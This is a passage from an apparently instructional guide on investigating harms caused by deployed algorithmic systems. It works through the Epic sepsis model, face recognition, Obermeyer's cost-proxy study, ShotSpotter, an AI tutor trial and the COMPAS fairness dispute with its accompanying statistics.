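The best-known example is a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that is often fatal. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked its scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly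 chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. These are the patients an early warning is meant to help, but they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases.

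The change of hospital may not explain the whole fall in AUC, because the researchers also changed how sepsis was defined and which scores counted. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of federal health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. To separate the causes, an investigator should test the model on the local patients twice, once against each definition. If it does well only on the developer's definition, the model works at the new hospital but was trained to predict the wrong thing.

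Later work shows that a model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. For the definition on which the hospitals had trained the model, the AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactic acid test, a common early step when sepsis is suspected. Some of the model's measured accuracy therefore came from scores produced after doctors had begun to act.

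Hospitals can train the second version, released in 2022, on their own patients, and it is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, most of them false alarms, to catch one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

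Even a careful local test can overstate the accuracy of a model that is already in use. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used those orders as part of their definition of sepsis, so an alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as having it. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from clinicians. An investigator can test a suspect system the same way once the deployer has stopped acting on its output.

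### Results by group and condition

As with the skin-cancer app, a good average can hide poor results for one group, and the average changes when the mix of users changes. Suppose a detector finds 90% of cases in group A and 50% in group B. If 95% of the cases in the developer's test come from group A and 5% from group B, the detector finds 88% of them overall. In use, where the split is 60% to 40%, it finds 74%.

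| Mix of cases | Found in group A | Found in group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test (95/5) | 0.95 × 90% = 85.5% | 0.05 × 50% = 2.5% | 88% |
| Use (60/40) | 0.60 × 90% = 54% | 0.40 × 50% = 20% | 74% |

The overall rate drops by 14 points, although the detector works just as well as before for each group. It already missed half of group B's cases in the test.

An investigator can use the same sum to check whether something besides the new mix lowered the detection rate. The expected rate with the new mix is 74%. If the measured rate is 65%, the mix accounts for 14 of the 23 points lost, and the other nine must come from worse performance within at least one group.

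A test needs enough cases from each small group to estimate the system's detection rate for that group. If only five of the 100 cases in a developer's test came from group B, finding three of them would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. With 50 cases from group B, finding half would narrow the range to roughly 36% to 64%. A developer who reports no significant difference between groups may have had too few cases to detect one.

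Splitting test results by something other than race or sex can sometimes reveal more. In the Mass General Brigham study, the AUC for the definition used in training was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, so the model was no worse at ranking Black patients. Its performance differed sharply between departments. For predictions over the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care. Easy cases also raised the overall AUC of 0.89 considerably, since about two-thirds of the visits ended with the emergency department sending the patient home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who included most of those with sepsis, the AUC was only 0.75.

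Test results for face recognition need to be broken down by group and condition together. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph failed most often on darker-skinned women. This was strong evidence of uneven performance, but police use a different function, which compares a suspect's picture with a database of faces. The American Civil Liberties Union tested that function in 2018 by using Amazon's Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of police mugshots. Raji and colleagues recount that the software falsely matched 28 of the members, a disproportionate share of whom were people of colour.

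Amazon objected that the test had used the default confidence threshold, while police should set it at 95% or 99%. Raji and colleagues reply that Amazon had promoted the product with thresholds of 80% or 85% and put the higher figures in manuals, and that at least one police client said it didn't know it had to change the setting. The test is therefore good evidence about the product as customers were likely to use it. It doesn't give the error rate at 99% or show whether the gap between groups would persist at that threshold.

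The size of the database also matters. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, a search through a million faces will produce about ten false matches. A false match contributed to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, another case Raji and colleagues cite. An investigator looking into an arrest like his needs the picture the police submitted, the threshold, the size of the database and the false-match rate for people like the suspect under those conditions. A general accuracy figure from the vendor does not provide this information. Finding that error rates are unequal does not settle whether they are also unfair, because some common measures of fairness conflict.

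### Comparing the inputs with the training data

If the system does worse in use than in testing, the investigator looks for a difference between the test data and the data from use. If *x* is the input and *y* is the correct answer, then *P*(*x*) is how often each kind of input occurs, *P*(*y*) is how often each answer is the correct one, and *P*(*y*|*x*) is how likely an answer is to be correct given the input. A difference between the two sets of data, called distribution shift, can take three forms, which show up differently in monitoring data.

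| What changes | Example | What monitoring shows |
|---|---|---|
| *P*(*x*), while *P*(*y*\|*x*) stays the same | A clinic starts to see more patients with dark skin | The inputs look different at once, before anyone knows the outcomes. Accuracy for each kind of input is steady, but the average moves |
| *P*(*y*), while cases with the same answer look as they did before | A disease becomes rarer | The detection rate and the false-alarm rate hold steady, but a smaller share of alerts is correct |
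| *P*(*y*\|*x*) | A new treatment makes a once-dangerous test result harmless | The inputs may look normal. The same scores now go with different outcomes, which only follow-up data can show |

By Bayes' rule, a change in how common a disease is also changes *P*(*y*|*x*). The second form differs in that *P*(*x*|*y*) stays fixed. Sick patients look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them.

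Among the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, 2.2% to 7.1% of visits involved sepsis. Suppose a model catches 60% of cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of other patients. Its alerts will be correct 31% of the time at a hospital where 7.1% of patients have sepsis, but only 12% of the time at one where 2.2% do. Staff at the second hospital may well conclude that the model is broken, although it is just as good at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. The patients at the real hospitals differed in other ways too. The site with the least sepsis had the lowest rate of false alarms among patients without sepsis, so its alerts were correct 20% of the time, compared with 13% at Michigan.

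A change in *P*(*y*|*x*) is the easiest to miss, because a dashboard that tracks only inputs will not show it. The remedy is to check the outcomes of a sample of cases regularly. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for every week of their almost six-month study and detected no drift. An investigator should also check whether new billing rules, for instance, have changed the definition of *y*, because the recorded outcomes can then change even if the patients do not.

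Any two datasets differ, so to treat a difference as the cause of a failure, an investigator has to show that the system does worse on the inputs that are new or more common. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads (NHTSA, 2026). An obvious possible cause is that the training data included too few flooded roads. Investigators could conclude this if the training and test data contained few such roads, and if the software also failed on other recordings of deep water but handled shallow puddles.

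### Evidence that would overturn the verdict

A single miss doesn't prove that a system fell short of its specification. If the developer promised that a detector would find 90% of cases, a detector that met the promise would still miss three or more cases out of 20 about a third of the time. It would miss eight or more in fewer than one in 2,000 such samples. A deployer who accepted a 10% miss rate may have made a bad decision, but a system that stays within that rate has not failed at its task as specified.

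The verdict also depends on where the error came from. On 12 January 2026, two months after Waymo's fix, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, bases this account on video and records. Someone who saw only the bus's footage would probably have blamed the driving software. The wrong answer came from a person, though the software isn't entirely cleared, because a car that could read the signals would not have needed help. An investigator who left remote assistance out of "the system" would therefore reach a different verdict from one who included it. NHTSA's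 request to Waymo defines the system to include related parts "on or off the vehicle".

The conclusion can also change if the system was used outside its stated conditions. Police in Las Vegas used pictures classed as "non-suitable" in almost half of one year's face-recognition searches, according to documents that Raji and colleagues cite. If the vendor had clearly excluded such pictures, a false match from one of them is weak evidence that the software fails at its stated task. The evidence is much stronger if the vendor knew that police routinely submitted them and gave no warning, because poor pictures were then part of normal use. If someone had tampered with the inputs, the case would be an attack instead of an accident.

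Finally, the system may have done what its developer trained it to do. Scoring the Michigan patients by Epic's own definition of sepsis would show whether this was true of its first model.

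## Testing whether a system that did its task caused the harm

To find out whether a system did its task and still caused harm, an investigator compares its output with the outcome its developer trained it to predict, called the label, and with the outcome that matters to the people it affects. If the output agrees well with the label but poorly with the outcome that matters, the evidence points to a specification failure.

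| Agreement with the label | Agreement with the outcome that matters | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | A specification failure, because the label is a poor proxy |
| Poor | Poor | A robustness failure, and possibly a poor label as well |
| Good | Good | A cause the scores don't capture, such as an interest missing from the objective |

Both checks concern calibration, the agreement between a score and the outcome it stands for. The investigator looks at what happened to people with the same score. As with accuracy, checking each group separately is important. Calibration across groups A and B requires that people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups: E[*Y* | *R*, A] = E[*Y* | *R*, B], where *R* is the score and *Y* the outcome. Some other definitions of fairness conflict with this one, but it suits a score that decides who gets help.

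### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The care programmes gave patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because these are expensive, hospitals wanted to offer them to the patients who would benefit most, and assumed those were the ones with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

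Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but this team had its inputs, scores and objective, as well as the patients' later records. The team studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to calculate a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit from enrolling.

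The label was the patient's total medical cost in the coming year. The two checks gave very different results:

| Patients compared | Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the median score | Average cost | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| In the top 5% of scores | Average cost | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| At the 97th percentile | Average number of chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and White patients with the same score differed in cost by only 3% to 4%, so an investigator who checked only cost, which the algorithm was trained to predict, would have found no fault with it. But Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients at that percentile.

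Counting conditions can understate illness in people who see doctors less often, because the count includes only recorded diagnoses. The researchers therefore also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. These measurements also require a visit, but they don't depend on a doctor having recorded the right diagnosis. An investigator should look for a similar second measure whenever the first could be distorted in the same way as the label.

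Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how the gap affected enrolment. They compared the White patient just above the 97th percentile with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the group above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase indicates the size of the disparity, but a better algorithm might not achieve it. The swaps used each patient's actual conditions, which a real algorithm would have to predict from the previous year's claims.

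### Why cost misled

Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, although cost seems a reasonable proxy for illness because sicker people generally need and receive more care. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was still $1,144. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

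Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Even with insurance, poorer patients can find it harder to get to a clinic or take time away from work and children. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust the health system less. In one trial they cite, Black patients were randomly assigned to doctors and took up more preventive care when the doctor was Black. The algorithm had no information on race, but predicting spending accurately was enough to reproduce the difference.

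Black patients in the sample were considerably sicker than White patients, with 1.9 chronic conditions on average against 1.2, and the algorithm's scores didn't fully reflect this. Someone who compared only average costs and scores would have missed the problem and might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, who on average cost more ($8,442 against $7,540) and had slightly higher scores (the 52nd percentile against the 50th).

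The industry's own test did not help either, because the Society of Actuaries measured the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

The manufacturer had a reasonable defence: the programme was partly meant to save money. Cost might have been the right label if that had been the only purpose, but the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. Such programmes also save money by preventing crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore have had reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs.

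### Training on other labels

The researchers tested the label directly by training three new models with the same method and data, each to predict something different. They then took patients kept out of the training data and compared the 3% that each model scored highest. The table shows the share of each outcome that these patients accounted for and the proportion of them who were Black.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
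|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well on all three outcomes, so accuracy alone was not a strong reason to reject any of them. But the proportion of Black patients almost doubled between the first label and the last. Since only the label had changed, the experiment is much better evidence of the cause than the original disparity was. An investigator who has the training data can run the same kind of experiment, which may take less effort than arguing at length over what the developer should have intended.

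The team then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The team and the manufacturer then kept the same data, inputs and training process but trained the system to predict an index combining health and cost instead of cost alone. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This result came from stored data, and the manufacturer had not yet put a new version into use.

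Obermeyer and colleagues point to similar proxies in other fields. Credit scores predict outcomes that depend on income, so they incorporate disparities in jobs and pay. Hiring software may predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect the supervisors' prejudices. Rating hospitals by deaths or readmissions penalises those that treat poorer patients. In each case the investigator should ask how the label was recorded and whose decisions affected it.

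### Interests left out of the objective

Some systems harm people whose outcomes they were not built to predict. Hoffmann attributes the erratic shifts at Starbucks to scheduling software designed around only one side's needs. Checking the software's forecasts against actual customer numbers would not reveal the harm, because workers' hours could be unpredictable even if the forecasts were perfect.

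Scheduling software gives no weight to steady hours if its objective has no term for them. Suppose a shop needs 48 hours of work a week from two employees on the same wage. Giving each 24 hours costs the same as giving one 36 and the other 12, so the objective does not favor the even split. The software will also cancel a shift at the last minute if that saves a dollar.

In this kind of failure, the system does well on its own measure while harming people whom that measure leaves out. An investigator can look for it by listing everyone the system affects and checking whether the objective or its constraints take their interests into account. For a shift-scheduling system, the next step is to rerun past weeks with an added rule, such as two weeks' notice of every shift. If hours become much steadier, the lack of that rule probably contributed to the harm. Otherwise, the cause may be something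 else, such as managers changing the schedules by hand. It also helps to know how erratic the hours were before the software was introduced.

### Costs moved elsewhere

A system can also improve one service while making another worse. According to a 2024 evaluation that Hoffmann cites, dispatches doubled to about 70 a day after Chicago began using ShotSpotter, a gunfire detector. Officers reached 911 calls later and were less likely to make an arrest.

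The delay could have had either kind of cause. If most alerts were false, the detector was wasting officers' time, which is a robustness failure. If most were real, the detector did its job and the city hadn't provided enough officers to answer both the alerts and the calls. If each dispatch occupied two officers for half an hour, 70 dispatches a day would take up 70 officer-hours, whether or not anyone had fired a gun.

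To measure the false alarm rate, an investigator should request the original classification of each sound as well as the final one, since the two may differ. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis, recounts court testimony in which a ShotSpotter analyst confirmed that the company changed classifications on customers' instructions.

When a system displaces harm onto another service, that service starts to do worse when the system arrives, although the system's own results may look fine. The timing is therefore important, but the date is uncertain here. Hoffmann puts the rollout in 2016, while *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), a study of predictive policing in Chicago, says the police started using the detector in 2018. Simply comparing the years before and after would also pick up the effects of the pandemic and any changes in police staffing. It would be better to compare districts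 that got sensors at different times, and to check whether delays were worst when few officers were free. If delays grew just as much in places without sensors, the detector was probably not the main cause.

Chicago announced in February 2024 that it would end the contract. In August 2025 it settled a class action by agreeing that an alert alone does not justify a stop or a pat-down, according to *Operational Agency*. The settlement addressed harm to people whom officers stopped after an alert. That harm is separate and would need its own investigation.

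### Outputs that shape later data

In a feedback loop, a system's output influences the data that developers later use to train or update it. Predictive policing is the standard example. The software predicts recorded crime, and police record more crime where they look harder, as Obermeyer and colleagues note. If police use the forecasts to decide where to send officers, the forecasts can affect the records used to make the next ones.

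The strength of the effect depends on the data and on how the police use the forecasts. For example, two districts might have equal crime, but past practice has put 60% of patrols in district A. Each month, residents report 40 crimes in each district, and patrols find 20 more across both, split in proportion to patrol levels. The software then sets new patrol levels from the latest records.

| Records used | How the police assign patrols | Share in A after one month | After two months |
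|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes found by patrols | In proportion to recorded crime | 60% | 60% |
| Patrols' finds and residents' reports | In proportion to recorded crime | 52% | 50.4% |
| Patrols' finds and residents' reports | All to the district with more recorded crime | 100% | 100% |

In the first row the original imbalance persists because the patrols' finds match where the patrols went. Residents' reports almost remove it in the second row. The third row includes the same reports, but sending everyone to the "worse" district makes the imbalance total. An investigator therefore can't assume that a loop exists, or that it is getting worse, just because a system learns from police records.

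The investigator looks for a rise in recorded outcomes where the system directs attention, without a similar rise in a measure the system can't influence. For policing, that measure could come from a survey of victims or a few randomly assigned patrols. The investigator can also work out how much of the new training data exists only because of the system's earlier output.

Recommendation systems are a deployed example. An audit that Hoffmann describes found that Amazon's search engine ranked products with vaccine misinformation above products that debunked it. People who interacted with the misleading products were then more likely to see similar ones on their home page. The recommender was promoting what seemed popular and relevant, as its designers intended. Ranking by engagement on social media has the same problem.

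The audit is good evidence that customers' behaviour changed the recommendations. A feedback loop also requires the recommendations to change customers' behaviour. Amazon could test this by withholding the misleading products from a random group of customers and comparing what they and other customers later searched for and bought.

### Whether the omission caused the harm

Every objective leaves out almost everything people care about, so finding an omission does little to show that it caused the harm. Hoffmann counts a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. For a specification failure, the investigator has to show that including the missing outcome in the objective would have changed the output, that the output affected people's decisions, and that those decisions led to the harm.

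The hospital study's strongest evidence is about the system's output, because changing the label changed which patients got the highest scores. The study also has evidence on enrolment decisions. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. If the hospital had kept the enrolment rate for each band of scores but chosen patients at random within each band, the Black share would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9%, and ignoring the scores and enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health overall would have made it 29.2%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, although the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant.

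However, the scores were not the only influence on who enrolled. Enrolled patients accounted for 2.9% of all costs, while the same number of patients with the highest predicted costs would have accounted for 10%. Doctors' choices and administrative factors, such as which practice a patient attended, evidently mattered a great deal. A new label would have changed the list of patients that doctors saw, but perhaps not every decision they made about it. The same poor label would have harmed nobody at a hospital that ignored the scores.

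There is less evidence on how this affected patients' health. The study shows that Black patients had less access to extra care than equally sick White patients, which is a serious harm in itself, but it doesn't measure how many became sicker as a result. An investigator looking into one patient's death would have to establish whether a health-based score would have got that patient extra care, and whether that care would have prevented the death.

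### An AI tutor and lower grades

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Maryland that is harder to classify. The university had built a study assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o that answered questions from course materials, and wanted to know how it affected learning before offering it to all 40,000 students. In the autumn of 2025, researchers randomly gave 15 of 30 instructors access to it for their classes. The trial included 2,379 undergraduates.

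Liu, Sweet and colleagues reported the results in October 2026, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student down to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support (P < 0.10). Recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes fell by 0.90 standard deviations in the same-course comparison. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for other students.

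At first sight, this looks like a specification failure, because the university wanted students to learn but the assistant gave direct answers by default. Only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. About 74% of requests asked for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Good answers could have replaced the effort through which students learn.

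Other experiments make that mechanism plausible. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, report randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help, but those who lost it after about ten minutes of use then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

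This is hard to apply to Maryland because so few students used the assistant. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only about 15% of those with access ever tried it. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, by the education professor Bartanen (2026), adds that some 40% of these users had only one session. If the assistant harmed only its users, and 15% of the students in the same-course comparison used it, users' grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average (0.37 ÷ 0.15). That would put a middling student in the bottom 1%, which is hard to believe. Bartanen considers the low use reason enough to doubt the result.

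One possible explanation is that access also affected students who never opened the assistant. For example, an official AI tool may have made them feel freer to use other chatbots. A pseudonymous blogger, L O L G O P (2026), reports in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* that grades fell among non-users too, though this is weak evidence without the underlying figures. If the report is right, the harm came from introducing the tool into a course rather than from its answers, making this a case of integration harm. Another possible explanation is chance. With only 30 instructors, the two groups may have differed in how they taught or graded despite random assignment.

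The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, told Palmer that the study had produced no "clear findings", and the wider rollout is on hold. By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains in a larger trial of 7,200 students in 55 science and technology classes, where instructors designed AI tools to suit their own courses. These results suggest that design matters, but the trials differed in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

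A better test would randomly assign some classes an assistant that gives answers, some an assistant that guides students, and some no assistant. All the students would sit the same exam, marked by people who didn't know which class they came from. If grades fell only in the classes given direct answers, and mainly among students who used those answers, that would be a good case for a specification failure. Access to the assistant may well have lowered grades, but nobody has yet shown that the task it was given was the reason.

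## Deciding what an unequal outcome shows

When an AI system produces worse results for one group than for another, the gap can have four causes. The system may be less accurate for that group, it may have learned from a biased label, or it may be correctly predicting a real inequality. The people who use it may also have chosen a threshold or penalty that falls harder on that group. Any of these can produce the same result, such as twice as many false alarms, so an investigator needs other data to tell them apart.

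### A procedure for disparities

The investigator first settles which groups, which outcome and which people to compare, and then works down this table.

| Possible cause | Data needed | Result that supports it | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse accuracy for one group | Scores and recorded outcomes for each group, from the place of use | The system ranks people less well in one group, or the same score goes with different recorded outcomes | Usually a robustness failure |
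| Biased label | A second measure of the outcome that doesn't share the label's flaws, such as a survey of crime victims | Scores match the label equally well in each group, but not the second measure | Specification failure |
| Accurate prediction of an unequal world | The same data, plus each group's base rate (how common the outcome is) | Scores match both measures, and the groups differ on both | No error of prediction. Any harm comes from how people use the score |
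| Policy choice | The threshold, what happens to people above it, and records of who decided this and why | The gap changes when the investigator alters the threshold or the consequence and leaves the scores alone | Specification failure if the choice conflicts with what the people responsible wanted, and otherwise a decision that others may dispute |

The accuracy check comes first because a deployer should already have the scores and recorded outcomes. Checking the label takes longer because someone has to find or collect a second measure. Without that measure, the investigator can't tell whether the label is biased or the groups really differ, and the accident report should leave the question open. As with the tests of performance and task, the investigator should check every row of the table even after one fits.

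### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. American courts use such scores in bail and parole decisions, and sometimes in sentencing. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, tested COMPAS on defendants in Broward County, Florida, which used the score to help decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated a score of 5 or more, which the developer Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their final comparison covered 7,214 people, including these two groups:

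| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more, among people with no new arrest (false-positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored 4 or less, among people with a new arrest (false-negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Had a new arrest, among people who scored 5 or more (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

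ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their White counterparts to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score was about equally likely to be right for both groups, and other researchers found that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

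Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that both claims held in ProPublica's data. People with the same score had roughly the same rate of new arrests regardless of race, but the error rates differed by race at every threshold she tried. The two sides had measured different groups. ProPublica took everyone with no new arrest and counted how many had high scores, while Northpointe took everyone with a high score and counted how many had a new arrest.

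There is little sign that COMPAS was less accurate for Black defendants overall. Given two defendants of the same race, it ranked their risk correctly 62.3% of the time if they were Black and 62.5% if they were White, which is poor for both groups. ProPublica found a clearer fault when it compared the sexes. Among people rated high risk (8 to 10), 61.2% of men reoffended within two years but only 47.5% of women, so the same rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County didn't use.

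### Why both claims held

Chouldechova links the figures in the dispute with one equation, which takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose a group has *N* people and a proportion *p* of them reoffend. The score misses a fraction FNR (the false-negative rate) of the reoffenders, so it correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) people. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

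FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A score with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups performs equally well in both on the measures Northpointe would choose. The last two factors are then 0.667 and 0.65, and their product is about 0.433. If half of one group reoffends, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 and the false-positive rate is 43%. If 40% of the other group reoffends, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.667 and the rate is 29%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

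In Broward County the gap in false-positive rates was 21 points. Giving White defendants the Black base rate, while keeping their own positive predictive value and false-negative rate, would raise their false-positive rate from 23% to 38%. Giving Black defendants the White base rate in the same way would lower theirs from 45% to 27%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for 15 to 17 of the 21 points, depending on which group's base rate is changed. Most of the rest arises because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White ones, which is also expected when one group has more high scores and everyone faces the same threshold.

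Chouldechova calculates that if courts equalised both the false-positive rates and the PPV, the score would have to miss around 70% of Black defendants who reoffend. Courts could instead equalise only the false-positive rates, by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants. If both groups had the White defendants' error rates, 70% of Black defendants above their threshold would be arrested again, compared with 59% of White defendants above theirs. The label "higher risk" would then mean something different for each group, which Northpointe's measure is meant to prevent. Chouldechova thinks this may still be the best option in some cases.

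The effect of the gap in error rates depends largely on what happens to people with high scores. If a high score adds ten months to a sentence, the 21-point gap means that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants serve about two months longer on average than White defendants. If a high score brings extra help instead, a false positive may benefit the person. An investigator can't tell which happened from the error rates alone, and also needs the court's rules and records.

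Differences in charges and criminal records explain only part of the gap. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

### Why better accuracy does not remove the conflict

Suppose a much better score has a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1 in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 40%, the false-positive rates fall to 10% and 6.7%. The gap shrinks from 14 points to about three, so it affects far fewer people. But people in the first group who won't reoffend are still one and a half times as likely to get a false alarm as those in the second. As long as PPV and FNR are equal across the groups, that ratio depends only on the base rates.

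Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They required calibration within each group. They also required reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders likewise. Call these averages *y* for reoffenders and *x* for non-reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to:

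(1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the equation can hold for both only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Prediction is then perfect, with every reoffender scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0. Otherwise, all the conditions can be met only if the groups have equal base rates. Meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

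An investigator can also calculate how much conflict between fairness measures has to remain. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives a formula for scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. It adds the calibration gap between two groups to the gaps in average score among people with the same outcome, giving more weight to outcomes and scores where both groups are well represented. This total equals the score's mean-squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the people with the outcome and its share of those without it. In ProPublica's data, counting only Black and White defendants, Black defendants made up 66% of the people with a new arrest and 55% of those without one, a difference of about 0.12.

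Halving the mean-squared error therefore halves the total, but as long as base rates differ, the total is zero only when the error is zero. A fairness adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. Gaps in opposite directions also cancel in the sum, so the total can be small even when two gaps are large.

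Parts of the conflict are avoidable. Elzayn and Goldin note earlier work showing that calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates if designers handle the scores and the decisions separately. But by Chouldechova's equation, the PPV of those decisions will still differ between groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal PPV and equal error rates can both hold if people change their behaviour in response to the system, because base rates are then no longer fixed. This result is theoretical, and we shouldn't assume that any court or welfare office has met its conditions.

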